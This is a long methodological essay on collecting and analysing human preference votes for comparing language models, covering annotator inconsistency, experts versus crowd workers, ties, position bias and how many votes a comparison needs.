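*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* makes the case for treating disagreement as error. Annotators may be biased, or may lack the knowledge or time to judge an answer properly, so their votes can differ from what they would want if they were better informed. The paper proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula for how closely each annotator's votes are likely to match their true preferences. Simply averaging the votes would let annotators who all miss the same factual mistake outvote the one who spots it.

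Zhang and colleagues take the opposing view that many dissenting votes correctly report what someone wants, and that a reward model should represent the division instead of picking a winner. The two views fit different items. An expert could settle a dispute about a false medical claim, but not one about which recipe for refried beans, written in the style of *Jabberwocky*, is more charming. *Beyond the Binary* adds a situation that fits neither view well, in which the two answers paraphrase each other and voters may have almost nothing to choose between.

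Both views assume that each voter has a preference to report, accurately or not. Ghafouri and colleagues dispute this and sort responses into four categories. Non-attitudes are answers from people who have no view, and the researchers would exclude them or give them less weight. Constructed preferences are weak views that people form on the spot. They contain some information, but different wording might have produced another answer, so the researchers would ask better questions. Measurement artifacts result from a failure of the task, such as an annotator misunderstanding the scale, and the researchers would repair the task or screen the annotators. Genuine preferences reflect people's own values or tastes, and are the only responses the researchers would train on unchanged.

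Their first test used the 44 cases in PRISM in which one person had given identical text two scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers coded each case on five questions, including whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They classed 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four (9%) as artifacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. One person gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference because a reader could see the reply as balanced or as evasive. Another person gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question. They classed this as an artifact because the higher score suggests the person had not read the reply.

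The researchers acknowledge that their categories are interpretations of the text. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classed as non-attitudes, but this result is partly circular because the coders had already asked whether a preference about such content was plausible. The study selected only inconsistent cases, so the 57% is a share of inconsistencies, not an estimate of how many votes are non-attitudes.

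The second test checked whether wording affected the PluriHarms ratings, in which each person scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Seven pairs of prompts were similar enough to compare. The researchers judged three of those pairs to be the same request in different words, yet in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons on these three pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

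The averages show that scores changed in different ways on different pairs. On the reactor pair, the mean score fell from 80 to 65 between the two wordings, so many people moved in the same direction. They may have reacted to superficial wording, or seen a difference in danger where the researchers had judged there was none. On a pair about reverse-engineering software, the mean hardly moved (48 against 49), yet 22% of annotators changed their score by more than 30 points. Those changes cancelled out, so individual annotators seem to have been inconsistent. But nobody in PluriHarms rated exactly the same prompt twice, so it's unknown how many would have changed their scores without any rewording.

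The finding with the largest practical consequences is that filtering out less consistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm, but the paper's appendix supports only 11%. For each of the 150 prompts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. When they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, the verdict differed from that of the full pool on 17 prompts, or 11%. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it differed on 11 prompts. The 18.6% is close to the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, but filtering would change only the first 17. Even the 11% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because drawing from a random half of the annotators would also flip some verdicts on prompts with scores near 50.

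More seriously, the filter can count careful raters as less consistent. It measures inconsistency by how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, compared with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who gives every privacy prompt the same score therefore counts as more consistent than someone who carefully separates trivial privacy prompts from serious ones. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts as more harmful by 13 points on average, but this doesn't show that the more lenient half was wrong.

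All of this evidence comes from ratings, and pairwise votes may be more reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than answering questions about abstract preferences, and that many judgments probably reflect stable preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better. Their examples show that some recorded preferences are not preferences in any useful sense, but it is unknown how common these are among pairwise votes.

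They also argue that inattention can't explain everything, because the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording. Nor, they argue, would a richer noise model with separate error rates for annotators and items be enough, because a vote with no information needs different treatment from one that is informative only for a particular wording. For a ranking, this distinction often matters less than they suggest. If the site assigns sides at random, people with no preference only add random votes, as careless clickers do. The distinction matters more to someone collecting votes and deciding what to fix, because closer supervision reduces carelessness but can't give anyone a preference between two equally good greetings.

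### Telling the cases apart

A collector can separate these explanations by going back to the same people to repeat the exact item, swap the order of the two answers, reword the question and ask for reasons.

The first test is to show annotators the same comparison twice, because the other tests need the result as a baseline. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person. They suggest showing the repeats in a later session if possible, and otherwise leaving at least 20 items in between. If passing requires 15 matching choices out of 20, 2% of people who click at random would pass, compared with 99% of people who make the same choice nine times out of ten. Someone who judges only 100 items would have to repeat 20% of them to reach 20 repeats. In the paper's example, repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 collection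 adds $250 to the cost.

Repeat votes, where a person judges the same comparison twice, should cover many people and many kinds of comparison. This helps separate careless voters, who change their votes on all kinds of comparisons, from comparisons so close that even careful voters change theirs.

Repeating a comparison with the two answers swapped catches people who always favour one side, who would look perfectly reliable in an exact repeat. Pairs of identical answers are another simple check. Qiu and colleagues included such pairs in their similarity task, and 46 of 48 judgments correctly gave them the top score. In a preference task, people should call identical answers a tie or, if ties aren't allowed, pick each side about half the time.

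A reworded question should keep the same meaning. "Does this response assist the user effectively?" is a fair substitute for "Is this response helpful?", but "accurate and complete" is not a fair substitute for "accurate", because it adds a criterion. The same person should answer both versions, with a delay between them. If different people answer each version, their differences get mixed up with the effect of the wording. Changed answers are evidence that wording matters only if they are more common than when the same question is repeated exactly.

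Collectors need to ask voters for their reasons, because someone who misunderstands the question can still pass every consistency test. A short menu of reasons may not be enough. Annotators in the mouse-tracking study picked from five options, such as "more accurate" and "more concise", and the link between the reason they chose and their agreement fell just short of statistical significance. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the criteria. A collector can also show each voter the opposing reason and ask whether it is sound. Voters who then withdraw their choice probably made a mistake, while those who accept the opposing reason but keep their choice probably have different tastes.

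| Pattern in the same people's votes | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choices change on exact repeats of many kinds of item | Careless voting | Remove the voter |
| Careful voters change on the same few items | No preference, or answers too alike | Record a tie or drop the item |
| Choices follow the side, not the answer | Side habit | Remove the voter |
| Choices survive a repeat but change with the wording | Preference constructed on the spot | Improve the question and report its wording |
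| Choices are stable, but reasons show different readings of the question | Misunderstanding | Clarify the instructions and ask again |
| Choices are stable, and reasons show different needs | Taste | Keep both groups and report the split |

An arena can't easily run these tests on its visitors because they learn which models wrote the answers as soon as they vote. It could instead send a sample of its items to a paid panel, though the panel's tastes may differ from the visitors'.

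The tests are also more informative about groups of votes than about any single vote. If a fifth of the votes are coin flips and the rest always repeat, a vote that changes must be a coin flip. But half of the coin flips will repeat by luck, so 11% of the votes that pass the test are still random.

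## Choosing who judges and what they are asked

Before voting starts, the collector decides who will vote and whether the form allows ties. A repeat test can expose an unreliable vote, but it can't recover a tie that the form didn't allow or show what a different group of people would have chosen.

### Experts or crowd workers

MultiPref allows a direct comparison of experts and crowd workers, because two experts and two crowd workers judged each of its 10,461 items. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports 227 annotators and defines the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so the analyst needs a rule for splits to get an expert verdict on half the items. Jha avoided such rules by focusing on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other.

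The experts and the crowd workers picked opposite winners on 9.2% of those items. On another 14.4%, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. The pattern was similar on MT-Bench, a benchmark whose creators judged the same answers as the experts they recruited. Each group was unanimous on 246 comparisons, and the two groups picked opposite winners in 8.5% of them.

Jha considers 9.2% a minimum, because items on which each pair agrees are easier than average. But four people from a single population would also split two against two on some items. With 73% agreement and no ties, two pairs drawn from that population would name opposite winners on 7% to 11% of the items on which each pair agrees. The rate is lowest if every item splits opinion 84 to 16, and highest if 46% of items are unanimous and the rest are coin flips. The 9.2% falls within this range, so it isn't by itself evidence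 that experts and crowd workers want different things. A better test would regroup the same four votes into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowd worker, and count the reversals again.

*VisionArena* (2024), a collection of votes on answers about images, includes agreement among experts as a baseline. On 100 battles, visitors agreed with experts 72% of the time when ties were left out, while the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. The sample is too small to distinguish those rates.

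On each of the two datasets in Jha's comparison, expert and crowd labels produced the same ranking of six models. But switching from experts to crowd workers on MultiPref changed the win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in roughly 3,500 items, so ordinary disagreement alone can cause shifts of about 1 point. The rest probably reflects a real difference between the groups.

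The order stayed the same mainly because few of the models were close together. Two neighbours swap places if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them, and Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. The closest pair was 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. To estimate the risk in longer rankings, Jha spreads the models evenly over the same 20-point range. With ten models, the gaps shrink to 2.2 points and each pair of neighbours has about a 20% chance of swapping, so the chance of at least one swap among the nine pairs is 86%. The estimated chance of at least one swap is 28% with six models and nearly 100% with twenty.

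This extrapolation assumes that the shifts are independent, follow a normal distribution and stay the same size as the ranking grows. Jha trusts it because resampling the real items also gave 28% for six models. However, the formula gives 28% only for evenly spaced models, and the real models were unevenly spaced. With the real gaps, it gives about 60%, as the closest pair alone contributes 38%. Matching the resampling result would require a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which would make the estimates 25% for ten models and 98% for twenty. The risk for a ten-model ranking is therefore uncertain, but in a public arena with hundreds of models, some will probably change places if the voters change.

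Rules for splits may also explain why the gap in quality between two models made so little difference to disagreement. Experts and crowd workers gave different labels on 48.1% of items in the third with the smallest gaps and 51.4% in the third with the largest, but the rules decided many of those labels. They certainly changed the headline figure:

| Label when two annotators in a group differ | Groups' labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
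|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (only items with two unanimous groups) | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Always a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| B over tie over A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A over tie over B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| A over B over tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |

Jha attributes the one unstable ranking to an imbalance in the dataset, where B wins 1.78 times as often as A. If models had been assigned to sides at random, a rule favouring A would have helped them all about equally. The models were probably not spread evenly across the two sides, which is a good reason to randomise the sides and to count a split as a tie.

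The choice of annotators also affects how good a model judge looks. The three model judges Jha tested agreed with the crowd majority 4 to 7 points more often than with the expert majority. Anyone reporting that a judge agrees with humans therefore needs to specify who the annotators were.

### The answer scale

People seem to order things more consistently when they compare them than when they score them separately. In Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both ways, with five experts for each type of painting. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings from 1 to 5. The experts made 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the numbers. However, comparisons lack the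 fixed standard that ratings provide, so a painting can win every comparison and still be poor. The result may not carry over to chatbot answers, which take longer to read than a painting takes to view.

The simplest comparison forces a choice between A and B. Adding a tie option lets people report indifference, but they must also decide how large a difference has to be before it counts. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) shows that crowd workers barely agreed on what counts as a tie. Kappa was about 0.25 when the analysis merged ties with one of the two sides, but fell to 0.07 when it merged the two sides and compared only whether workers had called a tie.

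Longer scales also record how strong a preference is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one, and notes that developers often reduce the answers to a binary label for training. Strength is still worth collecting because it helps distinguish opposing tastes from near-indifference, and strong preferences may be more stable in repeat tests. Response time may provide similar information without an extra question. *ResponseRank* uses it as a sign of strength, but compares each annotator's times only with their own because people work at different speeds.

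A collector must also decide whether to ask annotators about specific criteria or only about their overall preference. MultiPref's annotators judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall preference. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applies a strict rule to those judgments: the criteria settle the choice only if one answer is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. If one answer is more helpful and the other more truthful, the criteria don't settle the choice, and the overall vote is needed to show how the annotator weighed them.

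When workers rate a text on several criteria at once, their impression on one criterion can affect their ratings on the others. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) uses a design in which some workers rate a text on a single criterion and others rate it on all of them. A collector can copy this design in a pilot. If the truthfulness scores differ between the two groups, the extra questions are affecting the answers.

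### What a tie means

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that a tie is more informative about the prompt than about the models. Ties are usually taken to mean that the two models are equally good, but a weak model and a strong one will both answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The researchers had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 Arena prompts for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts with a subjectivity of 0. In a larger set of 106,000 battles, the gap between the models' ratings had almost no connection with how often they tied, although ties were 4% to 11% less likely in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps. Ratings that ignored ties also predicted later results slightly better.

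Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found the opposite pattern: closely matched models tied more often. Among pairs of Arena models with at least 200 votes that picked a winner, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall but 21.1% for pairs whose win rates were within 10 points of even. The correlation between the tie rate and the winning margin was −0.575. This may be partly because Lee's pairs were very uneven. The stronger model won 82% of the votes in the median pair, and a wide range of gaps makes it easier to see that uneven pairs tie less.

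The two studies also seem to count different things as ties. Arena's form had separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", which made up 18.7% and 17.0% of the votes in its log up to August 2024. Tang and colleagues report that 30% to 40% of the votes in their datasets were draws, which suggests that they counted both as draws. That would combine easy prompts that both models answered well with hard ones that neither could answer.

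Ties are also more common when the answers resemble each other. Bakshi and colleagues found that voters called a tie of some kind in 44% of battles between versions of one model, 43% between different sizes of one generation, and 35% between unrelated models. Most of this difference remained among pairs with similar gaps in score. Pairs of models that used similar wording also tied more often.

A tie is reasonable evidence that a voter had little preference between two answers, but weak evidence that the models are equal, because ties can come from easy prompts or related models as well as from similar skill. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* points out that a tie also differs from a split vote, since several people who choose "tie" are all indifferent, whereas people who choose opposite answers disagree.

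"Both are bad" is a different kind of judgment, because the voter compares the answers with their own standard, and that standard rose over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ordinary ties stayed flat. The better model's share of the remaining votes showed no trend in 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes.

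A change in the prompts could produce the same rise, but the rise was still 1.57 points a month after the researchers adjusted for the prompts' language, subject, difficulty and length. Votes from the same internet address on the same pair, cast more than a month apart, also showed a rise of 2.30 points a month. People voting for the first time were harsher the later they arrived, so the rise didn't depend on voters' experience with the site. The log doesn't contain the prompts' text, so unmeasured changes in what people asked could still account for part of the rise. Even so, a collector who merges the two buttons will see "ties" become more common among models that haven't changed.

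Model judges use ties differently from people. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, people picked a winner in 53% of the battles in which they thought both answers contained hallucinations (made-up information). The model judge picked a winner in 87%. Replacing people with a model can therefore turn many "both are bad" verdicts into apparent wins.

### Presentation order and attention checks

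The order in which answers appear usually has little effect on human judges. *PARIKSHA* repeated 10% of its comparisons with the answers swapped, and the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), where people scored several translations on one screen, a translation's position made little difference to its score. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that answer A won 49.94% of 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The paper links this even split to how the dataset was balanced, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. In Arena battles that began as ordinary chats, voters preferred the left-hand answer, which shows that page layout can matter.

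Putting the answers in random order stops an order effect from favouring any one model, but it doesn't remove the noise. Suppose people choose the left answer 55% of the time when two answers are equally good, and this bias adds a constant to the log-odds of choosing left. With random order, a true win rate of 70% will appear as 69.8%. If a judge chooses one side 90% of the time between equal answers, the same 70% will appear as 58%.

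Some model judges lean that strongly. The three that Jha tested reversed their choice on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of items when the answers swapped places. @LechMazur (2026) had models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median model reversed 45% of its decisive verdicts, and GPT-5.4 reversed 66%. Choosing at random would produce 50%, so position often determined GPT-5.4's choice. Near-identical stories are an extreme test, though, because there is little else to base a choice on.

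Averages can hide these reversals. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far answer A's share of wins departs from one half, and reports figures from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. A judge that favours the first answer on some items and the second on others can score zero on this measure. The swap results in *BayesJudge* (2026) show whether a judge mostly favours one position or favours each on different items. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second answer both times in 794 of 908 order-sensitive cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases, and chose the second answer both times in 68 of them and the first in 38.

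The safest remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdict reverses. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same after the swap, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it changed, which is no better than chance. Instructions are a poor substitute, since CIP's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* found that telling a model to avoid position bias increased how often it chose the second option by more than 5 percentage points in one format.

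A test of order effects should use the same output format as the real task. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied 924 pairs on which judges didn't begin their output with a verdict. Verdicts reversed on 89.7% of these pairs when judges were forced to give them in the first token (a word or piece of a word), and on 47.5% when judges could finish writing.

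Hiding model names until after the vote, as Arena and Compar:IA do, prevents a model's reputation from influencing voters. But 19% of Compar:IA's votes for a winner came from a mode in which users choose the two models themselves. These users know which models are competing, though not which one wrote which answer, so it makes sense to analyse their votes separately.

Catch items detect people who aren't reading by giving them comparisons with an obvious winner, such as a sensible answer against a reply to a different question. If passing requires 8 correct choices out of 10, about 5% of random clickers will pass, as will 99% of people who get each item right 95% of the time. The winner must be obvious to everyone, or the test will remove careful people because of their taste. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) warns that on ordinary items a careless vote often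 looks the same as a careful person's arbitrary choice between similar answers. It suggests asking for written reasons and using many votes to identify careless users.

The case for time limits is weaker. Reading speeds in the mouse-tracking study differed only slightly between annotators who agreed and those who disagreed, so a speed cut-off would remove many good votes. A maximum time would also discourage people from checking long answers. It is better to record the time and investigate only votes cast too fast for the person to have read the text.

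### What to record

Missing fields have already ruled out some analyses. Jha couldn't compare groups of annotators in HelpSteer2, because the release had combined scores and no annotator identities. The Arena data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) gives the time, language and task of each vote but not the voter, whereas the older log had a scrambled identifier that made it possible to follow the same voter over time. A collector should keep at least the following for every vote:

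- a lasting pseudonym for the annotator, and the group they came from
- which answer appeared on which side, and the exact version of each model
- when the person voted, how long they took and what text they could see (on Compar:IA, 11% of the conversations continued after the vote)
- the exact option they chose, with "tie" and "both are bad" kept apart and any strength rating left intact
- the wording of the question, and for a model judge the full prompt and output format

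## Deciding how many votes are needed

Once collectors have chosen the voters and the question, the number of votes needed depends mainly on the smallest difference they need to detect. In the simplest case, voters compare two models directly, each vote comes from a different person on a different prompt, and only votes for a winner count.

With n such votes between closely matched models, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. To clear that line in 90% of repetitions, the true rate has to lie a further 1.28 standard errors beyond it. The preference margin δ must therefore equal about 3.24 standard errors, and solving for n gives

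n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ².

The 90% is the test's power, its chance of detecting a difference that exists. Lee recommends this formula for planning human evaluations. Similar calculations are routine. For example, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether model judges favour their own medical answers, put the number needed to detect a 65% win rate at 114, where the formula gives 117. Accepting 80% power reduces the number of votes needed by a quarter.

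| Rating gap | Win rate | Decisive votes needed | Votes needed if a further 16% are flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | about 130 | 290 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 515 | 1,110 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 3,200 | 6,900 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 12,700 | 27,500 |

For gaps under about 100 points, the number of votes needed is about 1.27 million divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of votes. Confirming the 7-point gap between first and second place in Arena's November 2026 text ranking would take about 26,000 direct votes.

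These counts leave out ties. In Arena's older log, 35.7% of votes were "tie" or "both are bad", so getting 515 decisive votes would take about 800 votes. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides gives the same total, because it shrinks both the margin and the noise.

### What noisy and repeated voters cost

A flip rate of ε shrinks the margin to (1 − 2ε)δ, which multiplies the votes needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)². This factor is about 2.2 at the 16% flip rate implied by the agreement among OpenAI's labellers, and 4 at the 25% implied by Anthropic's figure. When voters use both labels equally often, the factor is one divided by kappa.

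Applying this factor to a gap taken from an arena would count voter carelessness twice. The 7-point gap already reflects the carelessness of Arena's voters, so the estimate of 26,000 votes accounts for it. The last column of the table is for someone who measured the gap with a careful panel and plans to repeat the comparison with a noisier one.

The factor is more useful for comparing prices between panels. A panel with a flip rate of 25% needs 2.56 times as many votes as one with a flip rate of 10%, so the 10% panel is better value if its votes cost less than 2.56 times as much. This comparison works only if the two panels have the same preferences, because a panel of like-minded people would have a low flip rate without representing anyone else.

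Votes from the same person also carry less information than votes from different people. If each person casts m votes, and any two votes from the same person have correlation ρ, the number of votes needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 30 votes per person and a correlation of only 0.05, this factor is 2.45, so the 515 votes needed for a 50-point gap become about 1,260, from about 42 people.

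*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) takes the most cautious approach, using the number of people as its sample size instead of the number of choices they made. Its 34 participants each compared several pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair personalised. That was enough people to detect a preference of about 74% with 80% power, but the observed preference was 62%, which would take about 136 people to detect. The paper therefore treats its result as descriptive. Counting only people is too strict if each person's choices vary a lot from one comparison to the next, but it avoids treating 30 choices that reflect one person's habit as 30 separate pieces of evidence.

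Other work also found that ignoring who cast which vote makes a dataset look more conclusive than it is. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), simulations needed a larger budget to reach significance when they tracked raters' behaviour across items. The best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

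An error shared by all voters can make a small margin impossible to detect. Lee calculates that detecting a margin of 0.05 takes 1,051 independent votes, or 1,174 if every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.0001. At a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because the shared error alone leaves a standard error of 1.58 percentage points, above the test's limit of 1.54.

Lee found almost no correlation between votes on the same prompt in the Arena data, but the check could hardly have detected any, because more than 99.9% of the prompts for a given pair of models had only one vote. The check also would not have detected correlation between votes by the same person.

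### How often real comparisons are too small

Lee applied the formula to 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each. In six pairs (17.6%), the margin was 0.10 or less, so the better model won at most 60% of the votes. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which takes about 506 votes to detect.

The median pair had a margin of 0.321 and needed only 26 votes, which doesn't fit Lee's summary that most comparisons have small margins. But the pairs came from a period when models differed more than the leading models do now. The top fifteen models in Arena's November 2026 text ranking are all within 34 points of one another, so telling any two of them apart would take at least 1,100 direct votes. Arena averages only about a hundred per pair, so its ranking also relies on the models' battles with other opponents.

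Small margins also occur outside chat. Lee found margins of 0.10 or less in 14.2% of comparisons between generated images and 41% of pairs of models writing code, and concluded that code is hard to judge even when voters can run it. The evidence for this is weak because the figures include comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes, while the Arena pairs had at least 200. With ten votes, a model whose true win rate is 70% will have an observed win rate within 10 points of 50% about a third of the time.

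Pilot studies have the same problem. Lee suggests collecting 30 to 100 decisive votes, estimating the margin from them and putting it into the formula. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies that the full study needs 731 votes. But with only 50 votes, the 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from 42% to 70%. If the true rate were 70%, the full study would need fewer than 70 votes. The interval also includes 50%, at which there would be no difference to detect. A pilot can show that one model is far ahead, but it can't estimate a small margin precisely enough to determine how many votes the full study needs.

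It is better to start with the smallest difference that would change a decision. If a team would switch models only for a gain of 50 rating points, it needs about 515 votes whatever the pilot shows. If the budget is already fixed, the same formula gives the smallest margin that n votes can detect, which is about 1.62/√n. With 200 votes, this corresponds to a win rate of 61.5%, or a gap of about 81 points. Lee recommends publishing this figure next to the result so that readers know which differences the study was likely to miss.

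A study that ranks many systems needs a different definition of success. In *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked listeners which of two computer transcriptions of a piano recording sounded closer to the original. The study covered 24 systems, which made 276 possible pairs. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers simulated the study at several sizes and counted how often the simulations recovered a stable ranking, including a stable top five.

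| Simulated votes | Chance of recovering the ranking |
|---|---|
| 1,200 | 76% |
| 1,800 | 87% |
| 2,400 | 92% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

They collected 3,180 votes, fewer than 12 per pair. This was enough because the systems were very unequal, with about 640 rating points between the best and the worst. But two neighbours in the middle of the final ranking were only about 3 points apart, and confirming their order directly would take about 120,000 votes. A ranking can be stable as a whole while the order of some neighbours remains unknown. Someone using this method for an arena should simulate gaps like those they expect between the models they will rank.

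### Choosing prompts to save votes

Votes on prompts that both models answer equally well seem wasteful. Lee examines whether a collector can save votes by directing them to more revealing types of prompt. A vote on a prompt type with margin δ contributes information roughly in proportion to δ². If every type has the same margin, all allocations of votes are equally informative.

Lee also proves a worst-case result for margins that differ between prompt types. If the collector gives some type fewer votes than its share of the prompts, the difference between the models may lie entirely in that type. Allocating votes in proportion to each type's share protects against this, and no other plan can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor.

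Screening helps when a few types account for most of the difference between two models. In Lee's two-stage procedure, the collector gathers a small, equal number of votes on every type, then collects the remaining votes only on the 10% to 30% of types with the largest margins. Suppose there are ten equally common types, and one model wins 80% of the votes on one type and 50% on the others. Its overall win rate is 53%, which takes about 2,900 votes to distinguish from 50%. Screening with 23 votes per type and keeping the top three would nearly always keep the type where the models differ. The average margin among the three would be 0.10, so about 260 more votes would be enough, for a total of around 490. If the margin were 0.03 on every type instead, the 230 screening votes would be wasted.

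Real data have shown little of this benefit. When Lee replayed existing Arena votes with prompts grouped into coarse types, such as languages, screening didn't raise the average power and sometimes lowered it. Language may be a poor guide to where two models differ, so grouping by subject or difficulty could still help. On MT-Bench, where Lee treated each question as its own type, average power rose from 6.7% to 8.1%. Neither figure is far above 5%, the rate at which a test at the 5% level gives a false positive when there is no difference.

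Because screening limits the final votes to types on which the models seemed to differ, those votes can show that a difference exists somewhere but not which model people prefer overall.

Choosing a benchmark's prompts before voting starts involves a similar tradeoff. Lee argues that MT-Bench's 80 fixed questions make differences between models easier to detect because results vary less from prompt to prompt than they do on Arena. For pairs of models that appear in both, the median variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high on Arena.

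Much of that ratio probably comes from how the votes were spread across prompts. Almost every Arena prompt had one vote, so the calculation assigned all disagreement between voters to the prompts. MT-Bench had several votes per question, so Lee could separate some of that disagreement. Adding the separated part back gives 0.081 for MT-Bench and 0.102 for Arena, a ratio of about 1.3. Even this smaller ratio does not independently explain larger margins, because the total variance of a vote between two options is p(1 − p), which falls as the win rate p moves away from one half.

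The margins on MT-Bench are also not clearly larger than those on Arena. Their median was 0.285, compared with 0.321 for the well-sampled Arena pairs, and a tenth of them were below 0.047, compared with 0.082 for the Arena pairs. Lee's comparison at equal numbers of votes favours MT-Bench, with a median test statistic of 6.6 against 3.9 at 50 votes. But judging by its number of samples, that comparison seems to have included many more Arena pairs than the original 34, so the difference may come from the models rather than the prompts.

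Curating prompts can save votes if the curator knows where two models differ, but the result may not hold for other prompts. Suppose model A wins 65% of votes on hard reasoning prompts, which make up a fifth of what users ask, and 45% on everything else. A benchmark of reasoning prompts would need only about 117 votes to put A ahead, yet users would prefer B 51% of the time overall. Curated prompts therefore suit a developer checking whether a new version has improved at a particular skill. When choosing which model to give the public, the developer should use prompts that resemble the public's, even though the comparison may take many more votes.

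### More items or more votes per item

A collector with money for 1,000 votes can put one vote on each of 1,000 items, or ten on each of 100. If there are m items with k votes each, the variance of the average win rate is

item variance / m + vote variance / (mk).

Item variance measures how much the share of people preferring model A differs between items, and vote variance measures how much people disagree about the same item. With m items and k votes per item, the error from vote variance depends on the total number of votes, mk, while the error from item variance shrinks only when m increases. For a fixed total number of votes, one vote per item therefore gives the most precise average if items cost nothing.

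The size of the loss depends on the agreement rate. When two models are evenly matched and the agreement rate is 73%, the vote variance is 0.135 and the item variance is 0.115.

| Votes per item | Items | Standard error of the win rate | Equivalent votes on separate items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1,000 |
| 3 | 333 | 2.2 points | 521 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.7 points | 352 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.6 points | 195 |

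Collecting k votes on each item instead of one multiplies the total number of votes needed by 1 + (k − 1)κ, where κ (kappa) measures agreement between voters and is 0.46 here. A second vote on the same item adds less when voters agree more.

Items cost money too, particularly if experts write the prompts. The best number of votes per item is the square root of [(cost of an item / cost of a vote) × (vote variance / item variance)]. If an item costs four times as much as a vote, the formula gives 2.2 in the example, so two votes per item would be reasonable.

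Translation research supports spreading votes across many items. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, drew simulated studies from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. For a fixed budget, they recommend collecting one rating per item to cover as many items as possible. They also recommend giving raters equal workloads so that one person's habits don't dominate the result. The raters scored translations separately instead of choosing between two, and Riley and colleagues caution that other tasks may have different noise patterns.

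*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but it measures something other than a win rate. In its simulations, based on ratings of toxic and offensive text, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than spreading the same budget over more items. One of its main metrics is the average distance between a model's score for an item and the average human score. An error in the human average can make a good model look wrong on that item, and because distances are never negative, such errors don't cancel across items as they do in a win rate.

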